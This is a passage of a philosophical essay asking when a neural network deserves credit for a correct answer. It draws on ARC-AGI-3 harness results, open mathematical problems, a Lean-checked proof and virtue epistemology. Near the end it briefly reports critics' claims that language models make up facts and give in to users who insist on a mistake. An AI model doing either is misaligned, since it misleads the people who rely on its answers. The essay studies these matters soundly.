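The notes that Astra kept during its games are further evidence. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it devised. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" described a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. With the less helpful software, Astra lost its private thoughts after each move, and the notes were among the few means it had of carrying a discovery forward. This practical use distinguishes them from written reasoning that may have little to do with how a model reaches an answer. Researchers could test how far Astra relied on an entry by altering it and watching the next moves.

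### Does the model have the competence, or the model with its memory?

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It determines what the model sees at each turn, what remains from earlier turns and which tools are available. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarizes old material when the record gets long. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

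Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and old messages were summarized instead of deleted. Without these settings, it had to work out the game again after every action. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same scale. The company has an interest in the higher number, but its explanation is plausible. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly,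 even if they could learn games.

Both tests used the same weights, so if the competence is in the weights, the harness is part of the conditions under which the model exercises it. Memory is a legitimate condition because anyone can check, without looking at the score, whether a harness preserves reasoning, and learning a game over many turns requires remembering what happened. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

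ARC Prize reasonably replies that the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Keeping good notes is a useful ability, but one score seems to measure how well a model learns a game with a working memory, and the other how well it learns while managing its own memory through notes.

Some harnesses give a model more help than this. In April 2026, when the best official scores were still below 1%, a system that ARC Prize called the Human Intelligence Harness reached 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Its makers had built as much human intelligence into it as they could. Its successes are like the grammatical sentences of Aristotle's supervised speaker, since much of what made them correct came from someone else.

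The help can also come from another model. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a software company's test of its own product, reports that a small Gemini model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it received notes from a stronger model. The higher score shows that the small model could use good notes, but it is little evidence that the model could have discovered what was in them.

So the important question is where the information about the particular game came from. The Provider Adapter preserves only what the model observed in the game and how it interpreted those observations. Tools that a model makes for itself also add no outside information about the game. In one maze-like game, Astra could run code, and it wrote programs to find its way, handle combat and moving guards, and compare its predictions with what happened.

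Sometimes the competence belongs to the combination of a model and its harness. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a Qwen3 model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. By itself, the model often did very well on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. In a harness that let it write programs and call copies of itself, its performance on long tasks stayed close to its performance in training. To label a long list of questions, for example, the model wrote a program that cut the list into short pieces and sent each to a fresh copy, so no copy received an unusually long input.

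In that experiment, the bare model could label a short piece of the list, but only the system with the harness could process all of it. Sosa requires the basis of a competence to reside in the competent agent, so any credit for success on the full list should go to the whole system. We are less strict with people, and say that someone can multiply seven-digit numbers even if they need a pencil. The model wrote the program here, just as a person decides how to use the pencil, so the model arguably deserves a large share of the credit.

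### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem in mathematics is new in a stronger sense than a private puzzle, because even the person who posed the problem doesn't know the answer. If the problem really was unsolved, a model that solves it can't be copying a known solution. But some problems stay on lists of open questions even though someone has already solved them in an obscure paper, so researchers have to search the literature before they claim anything about the model.

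Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assembled a test from 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026 Astra solved 2 of them within a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 when all attempts are counted. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

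The most famous case followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified it a day later, after running several independent checking programs on an exported copy.

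This kind of check verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explained before the certification that people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and hides no extra assumptions. For the Riemann hypothesis, two tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the standard statement in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

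Proofs leave less room for luck than most answers. Someone who guesses that the Riemann hypothesis is true has a good chance of being right, but the guess would show nothing about their competence. Nobody could guess a long proof. And while a wrong rule can happen to give the right answer to a grid puzzle, a proof whose every step is valid can't be right for the wrong reasons, because it contains the reasons for its conclusion, whatever process produced it.

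Solving a new problem does not reveal how the model solved it. The model may have combined published techniques in a way nobody had tried. This hardly counts against it, since mathematicians often do the same, and researchers who test models on new combinations are looking for the ability to combine known parts correctly. But it does mean that a previously unsolved problem may not have required a new idea. One impressive proof is also little evidence that a model can solve a wide range of open problems. Astra failed on more than 60 of Epoch's 68 problems, so any competence it has at solving open problems covers a small and so far unpredictable part of them.

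According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge, the human collaborator, directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of the subject. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge may therefore deserve much of the credit for the choice of approach, but he can't have dictated steps that he did not follow himself.

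### Many attempts and a reliable check

A low rate of success per attempt can become a high rate overall. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of proving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a checker discards the failures, outsiders see only the correct proofs.

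A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts at a problem are not independent. In the extreme case, a model with an average success rate of 2% always solves the same 2 problems in 100 and never solves the others, so extra attempts don't help. The rise from 2 to 5 on Epoch's set suggests that extra attempts did help, but much less than the formula would predict if the problems were equally difficult.

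A success that emerges from 100 attempts need not be luck, because repetition can multiply the chance of success by at most the number of attempts. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct choices from ten options each. Random choice would find it once in 10⁵⁰ tries, and 100 tries would improve the chance only to one in 10⁴⁸. A model that finds the proof in 2% of attempts has therefore already ruled out nearly all the wrong possibilities. Similarly, a baseball player who gets a hit in 30% of attempts is excellent, because an untrained person would almost never manage it.

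The checker matters just as much. Suppose 2% of a network's proofs are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Then only 29% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. If it accepts only one wrong proof in 10,000, the figure rises to 99.5%. Lean is very close to a perfect checker for the theorem as stated.

Most tasks offer no strong check on an answer. On ARC-AGI-2, the best systems of 2025 wrote a candidate program for each puzzle, received feedback and revised it, a method *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop. With this method, the best score in December 2025 was 54%, compared with 37.6% for a model alone. But the examples in a puzzle are a weak check, because a wrong rule such as "keep the leftmost shape" passes if it happens to fit all of them. ARC-AGI-3 restricts this strategy in a different way because every move in the game counts, although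 a model can still try out plans in its reasoning before it acts.

Generating candidates and checking them can be a competence by Sosa's definition. A system that does both, and withholds any answer that fails the check, is disposed to answer correctly over a range of problems, and its generator and checker together explain why. Mathematicians also discard failed attempts, and nobody thinks less of a theorem for it. If the model runs the checker and revises its work in response, the success comes from one process. If instead a company runs a model on thousands of problems and people pick out the results worth announcing, the people do the selecting. The model may still deserve credit for a proof they pick, but the collection as a whole is poor evidence of the model's reliability. Judging its reliability from 722 manuscripts would require knowing how many problems it tried.

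## Which of this evidence could justify giving a network credit?

A network may deserve credit for an answer even if nobody can tell that it does, just as an archer may hit the target through skill when nobody is watching. But we need evidence to justify giving the credit, and which evidence matters depends on what credit requires. Sosa requires the success to manifest a competence. Other virtue epistemologists explain the link between ability and success differently, or add a condition about luck.

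### Greco on what explains a success

*Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (Greco, 2004) describes two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In one, Griffey sprints towards the wall, leaps and catches the ball. In the other, he trips and falls, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. He gets credit only for the first, because his athletic abilities explain only that catch. Likewise, Greco holds that someone deserves intellectual credit for a true belief only if their reliable cognitive character is an important part of what caused the belief.

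For Greco, the important causes are the ones a correct explanation would focus on, usually those that are abnormal or that matter for our purposes. Sparks can explain a fire in a car, but not in a welding shop, where there are always sparks. A person's abilities normally count as important because we depend on each other for information and care who is reliable. But an abnormal cause can take their place. If Smith reads the right time from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, the coincidence explains his success better than his ability to read a watch does.

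If a cause's importance depends on our purposes, so does credit. A user might explain a network's correct sum by its ability to add, while an engineer comparing two training sets might explain it by the data. *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* (2023) says that Greco later abandoned this account, partly because it could not deal with the case of Henry and the fake barns. *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience* (2018) also finds it inadequate. The simpler requirement that an ability help explain the success doesn't depend on how we rank the causes.

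### Pritchard on luck

Duncan Pritchard argues that success because of ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge. Kelp's *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* disputes this. Pritchard's own theory requires that a belief come from cognitive ability and that it be safe, which means roughly that it could not easily have been false. Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* explains that these two conditions carry equal weight. Henry has good eyesight, but his belief is not safe because he could easily have looked at a fake barn. If a demon always implanted true beliefs, they would be safe, but they would not come from the believer's ability.

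The safety condition needs adjusting for sums. In addition modulo 113, 55 + 71 is always 13, so even a lucky guess of 13 could not have been false. A more useful test is whether the process that produced the answer could easily have produced a wrong answer to this question or a similar one. Researchers can investigate this by changing the wording and the numbers.

The two conditions also correspond to two kinds of unfavorable evidence about a belief. Pritchard, in *Anti-luck virtue epistemology and epistemic defeat*, distinguishes evidence that a belief ran a significant risk of error from evidence that a safe success was not suitably related to ability. Evidence that adding a comma to a question would have changed a network's answer is of the first kind. The second kind includes evidence that the network copied the answer to a logic puzzle from its training data, even if it would reliably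 do so again.

### Lackey's visitor to Chicago

Jennifer Lackey objects that we know many things for which we deserve little credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her best-known case, in which Morris arrives at the station in Chicago, asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and believes the excellent directions he gets. Lackey thinks Morris now knows where the tower is, although he is right mainly because of the passer-by. If credit requires a large contribution from the believer, Morris doesn't deserve it, but if a small one is enough, Smith seems to deserve credit for reading his stopped watch.

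Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, like a quarterback whose pass leads to a touchdown through the whole team's competence. *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology* quotes him attributing such success to "a complex social competence only partially seated in that individual believer". The philosopher Wayne Riggs adds that knowledge requires credit only in the sense of attribution, not praise.

The reply works if we can explain why Smith doesn't deserve partial credit too. One difference is that a reliable exchange connects Morris's belief to the tower's location, while Smith relied on a stopped watch, which has no reliable connection to the time. A network that recalls Curie's birthday can also earn partial credit, because it depends on whoever wrote the date down much as Morris depends on the passer-by.

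### What each kind of evidence supports

The ratings in the table are judgements of how informative each kind of evidence is, on its own, about the four things to establish about a network.

| Evidence | Range | Seat | Conditions | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on unseen items | moderate | weak | none | weak |
| Circuit confirmed by ablation | moderate | strong | moderate | moderate |
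| Late rise in test accuracy | none | weak | none | none |
| New combinations and longer inputs | strong | moderate | none | weak |
| Altered versions of a task | strong | weak | strong | weak |
| Tracing of one answer | none | moderate | weak | strong |
| New problems | weak | weak | weak | moderate |

Success on new combinations and longer inputs is strong evidence of the range of problems a network can solve, because these inputs go beyond the training data. Results on altered versions of a problem are also strong evidence, because they show where success stops. An ordinary test supports conclusions only about more questions from the same source. Identifying a circuit lets researchers work out which inputs the network should handle, though other components may interfere. Solving one new problem shows little about which others the network could solve. The timing of a rise in accuracy and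 a trace of one answer show nothing about range.

Only a circuit confirmed by ablation is strong evidence of where the competence resides in the network, because it identifies components on which success depends. A trace identifies components that contributed to at least one answer. Success on new combinations can rule out memorized answers and some shortcuts. Success on an ordinary test can rule out memorization of the training items, but often doesn't rule out shortcuts. Failures on altered versions of a problem are usually consistent with several mechanisms, and solving a new problem shows only that the network had not stored the solution. A late rise in test accuracy shows that something inside the network changed, but two lookup tables can produce the same curve.

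If researchers state the relevant conditions in advance, altered versions are the best evidence about them, because they change one thing at a time. A circuit shows which parts must be intact and what form the input must take, while a trace shows only whether those parts were active on one occasion. New problems help a little if researchers also vary the software around the model, as ARC Prize did. Ordinary tests, new combinations and late rises don't separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the questions.

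A trace is the strongest evidence of manifestation because it concerns the answer in question. A circuit the network needs probably produced any given correct answer, but a backup or a stored answer may have done so. A long, valid proof is unlikely to be the result of luck, though people or other software may have supplied part of it. The three kinds of test can raise the probability that a competence produced a given answer, but they don't show what produced it. A late rise doesn't concern any particular answer.

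### Three invented networks

Suppose a network called the Adder can only add modulo 113. It gets every pair right, and ablations confirm that it relies on a circuit researchers understand. A second network, the Generalist, correctly answers 95% of new questions in mathematics, law and history, but nobody has examined its internal workings. A third, the Patchwork, adds three-digit numbers with 90% accuracy using several hundred heuristics. Researchers have identified these heuristics and can work out which ones supported any given answer. Each network has just answered a question correctly.

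Sosa, Greco and Pritchard should all credit the Adder for its answer. The circuit produced it, nothing odd happened, and the same circuit would have answered any similar question correctly. The competence is unimpressive because its range is narrow, but that doesn't reduce the credit for an answer within that range.

For the Generalist, the theories differ over what we still need to find out. Researchers can test for safety from outside by asking the same question in fifty ways. Sosa requires that a competence produced the answer, and Pritchard's ability condition concerns this too, but researchers can't observe it directly. Credit is easiest to justify on Greco's early account, which treats ability as the explanation until something odd turns up. His reason for that default is our interest in reliable sources, which extends to networks now that people rely on them for information. But that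 interest doesn't show that the network got this answer right through ability.

The Patchwork produces a sharper disagreement between Sosa and Pritchard, about knowledge rather than credit. Suppose it correctly answers 425 to 187 + 238, but 425's logit was only 0.05 higher than 435's, and adding "please" to the prompt would have put 435 ahead. If the heuristics singled out 425, Sosa can count the answer as apt, as he does the shot of the hunter who is almost too drunk to shoot. Pritchard would deny that the network knows the sum, because its answer could easily have been wrong. But he thinks that Henry's belief about the barn is apt, so he could still attribute the answer to the network's ability.

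Greco's verdict depends on the environment. He says that Henry isn't reliable at identifying barns in a county full of fake barns, however good his eyesight is elsewhere. If many ordinary wordings make the Patchwork fail on sums like this one, it isn't reliable in its environment and gets no credit. If the failure with "please" is a rare exception, the Patchwork gets credit. All three verdicts assume that a set of heuristics can be a single competence, but whether a set counts as one seems to be a matter of degree.

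### Must we know the mechanism?

Block's table of conversations suggests an argument that credit always requires evidence about the mechanism:

1. A network deserves credit for an answer only if one of its competences produced the answer.
2. A stored list or a shortcut could have produced any finite record of correct answers.
3. Evidence that fits two explanations equally well can't justify choosing between them.
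4. Only evidence about what happens inside the network can fit a competence better than a stored list or a shortcut.
5. Therefore, only evidence about the mechanism can justify giving a network credit.

Virtue theories of credit support the first premise, if we allow for shared competences. The second is logically true, and the third is hard to deny. The fourth premise is the weak one, because two explanations can both be possible without fitting the evidence equally well.

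Suppose a competence would answer 95% of certain questions correctly and a shortcut would answer 50% correctly. If the answers are independent, ten correct answers in a row multiply the odds in favour of the competence by

(0.95 / 0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 600.

If two explanations of a network's performance both predict 95% correct answers, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even ten thousand correct answers leave the odds between them unchanged. Behavioural evidence can justify choosing one if researchers ask questions for which the explanations predict different answers. Researchers exposed BERT's reliance on overlapping words this way, without examining its internal computations.

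Researchers can't design a test for a shortcut they haven't thought of, but looking inside a network may reveal one. But evidence about the mechanism can also mislead, since researchers have disagreed about what a circuit does even after successful ablations.

The argument is also stronger for single answers. If we knew that a competence produces 95% of the Generalist's correct answers, we could be 95% confident that it produced the latest one. Greco discusses a similar case, in which someone has a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning and believes it will lose. Most people would say that she doesn't know this until she reads the result in a newspaper, although the newspaper could also be wrong.

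Tracing an answer gives evidence about how the network produced that answer, not only about how often it works out answers of that kind. For most purposes, 95% confidence that the network worked out an answer is enough to justify giving it credit. If a great deal depends on whether it worked out a particular answer, we should trace that answer.

### People get credit without brain scans

Baseball fans credited Griffey with his catches without examining his brain, and teachers credit pupils on the basis of exams. It may seem unfair to demand more evidence before crediting a network. Greco's examples suggest that a track record matters a good deal. A poor fielder who makes the same spectacular catch as Griffey gets less credit, because his catch owes more to luck.

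The best reply is that we already know a lot about how people work. People have similar brains, so a pupil who can add probably uses one of a few familiar methods. They also have limited memories, so if a pupil correctly adds twenty randomly chosen pairs of ten-digit numbers, we can be sure the pupil hasn't memorized the sums. When this knowledge isn't enough, we look for more evidence. For example, a teacher who suspects that a pupil saw the exam in advance sets new questions or asks the pupil to work at the board.

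The same exam result is weaker evidence of competence in a network than in a pupil, partly because we know less about networks. A large model can also store far more text than a person, outsiders rarely know what it was trained on, and it may use shortcuts that would not occur to people. We apply the same standard to both, since in each case we ask how likely it is that something other than competence explains the result.

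Broad behavioural testing can make up for much of this difference. It is best at ruling out stored answers. No existing network could store the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, so success on random pairs rules out a lookup table even if we know nothing about the training data. Testing is also effective against suspected shortcuts. Reassurance about unsuspected shortcuts grows only gradually, as people with different suspicions write tests and the network keeps passing.

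Experience with other networks could eventually support these tests the way shared biology supports exams. If researchers examined many networks and found that those with a certain pattern of successes and errors nearly always used a general procedure, they could reasonably infer that an unexamined network with the same pattern did too. The evidence so far comes mostly from small networks. Those that added perfectly on the clock did not all use the same procedure, so one network is a less reliable guide to another than one person is to another. But where researchers identified the procedure, it was general, and that matters more for giving credit than which procedure the network used.

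### Virtue theories and language models

Several philosophers and computer scientists have applied virtue epistemology to language models directly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. Their virtue definition says that a model M knows a proposition p if and only if

p is true, M believes p, and M's cause for believing p is motivated only by truthfulness.

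A model believes p, in their sense, if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. The third condition comes from Linda Zagzebski, who thinks intellectual virtues aim at truth. It is much stricter than what Sosa or Greco requires, since neither would deny someone credit for reliably remembering dates just because they learned them partly to pass an exam.

The tests Fierro and colleagues propose are closer to Sosa's account. If a fact comes from the training data, researchers would trace the answer to a text that states it and check whether the model distinguishes reliable texts from unreliable ones. If the fact comes from the prompt, they would check that the model used the prompt. Fierro and colleagues also hope that studying the model's mechanisms will help separate recall from guessing. A model could pass all these tests without having any motives, so they are better tests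 of whether an answer manifests a competence than of whether it meets the definition.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue account was the most popular definition among the philosophers, with 62% agreeing with it. Of the computer scientists, 57% agreed with it.

| Question and answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
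|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? Yes | 11% | 34% |
| Do language models know things now? No | 54% | 31% |
| Could they know things in theory? Yes | 24% | 55% |
| Could they know things in theory? No | 33% | 21% |

The respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through mailing lists and contacts, and they were judging the models of 2024. The questions were also about knowledge, so someone who answered "no" might still give a model credit for a correct sum.

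Ísak Andri Ólafsson (2025) applies Sosa's own framework to language models in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*. He counts correct configuration as part of a model's shape and good data as part of its situation. He considers the objection that the purpose of language models is to produce plausible text, not true text, and replies that evolution shaped perception and memory for survival, yet they reliably give us accurate information. He concludes that a language model's prediction can be true because of its competence, and that the model can therefore have something like Sosa's basic grade of knowledge, but without belief.

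Ólafsson denies that current models can have reflective knowledge, Sosa's higher grade of knowledge, which requires a competence to judge whether one's first-order competence is working. He points out that models invent facts without being aware of it, but this shows that their self-assessment is unreliable, not that it is absent. The features for familiar names in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are too crude for reflective knowledge, but they suggest that the ability to judge one's own competence comes in degrees.

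He also compares opaque AI systems with Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Many philosophers think Norman's beliefs are unjustified. Unlike Norman, someone who has tested the Generalist on thousands of questions has evidence of its reliability, so they can be justified in trusting its answers even if they don't understand how it produces them.

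Philosophers who emphasise character are more sceptical. In *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap*, Zharov (2026) argues that language models imitate honesty, humility and love of truth without having them. He points out that models make up facts and give in to users who insist on a mistake. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also finds that models lack humility, but says training could improve this, for example by rewarding a model for expressing uncertainty accurately and for declining to answer when it lacks evidence.

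Zharov would probably not accept such training as a remedy, because he thinks imitating a virtue differs from having one, partly in motive. If credit requires a love of truth, nothing in the table of evidence could justify giving a network credit, since none of it concerns motives. Even the Adder would get no credit for a sum it can't get wrong. That requirement seems too strict for credit in Sosa's sense, which he extends even to a puppet. Zharov says the Turing Test measures linguistic competence, so he seems to allow that a machine can have a competence without being a responsible knower.
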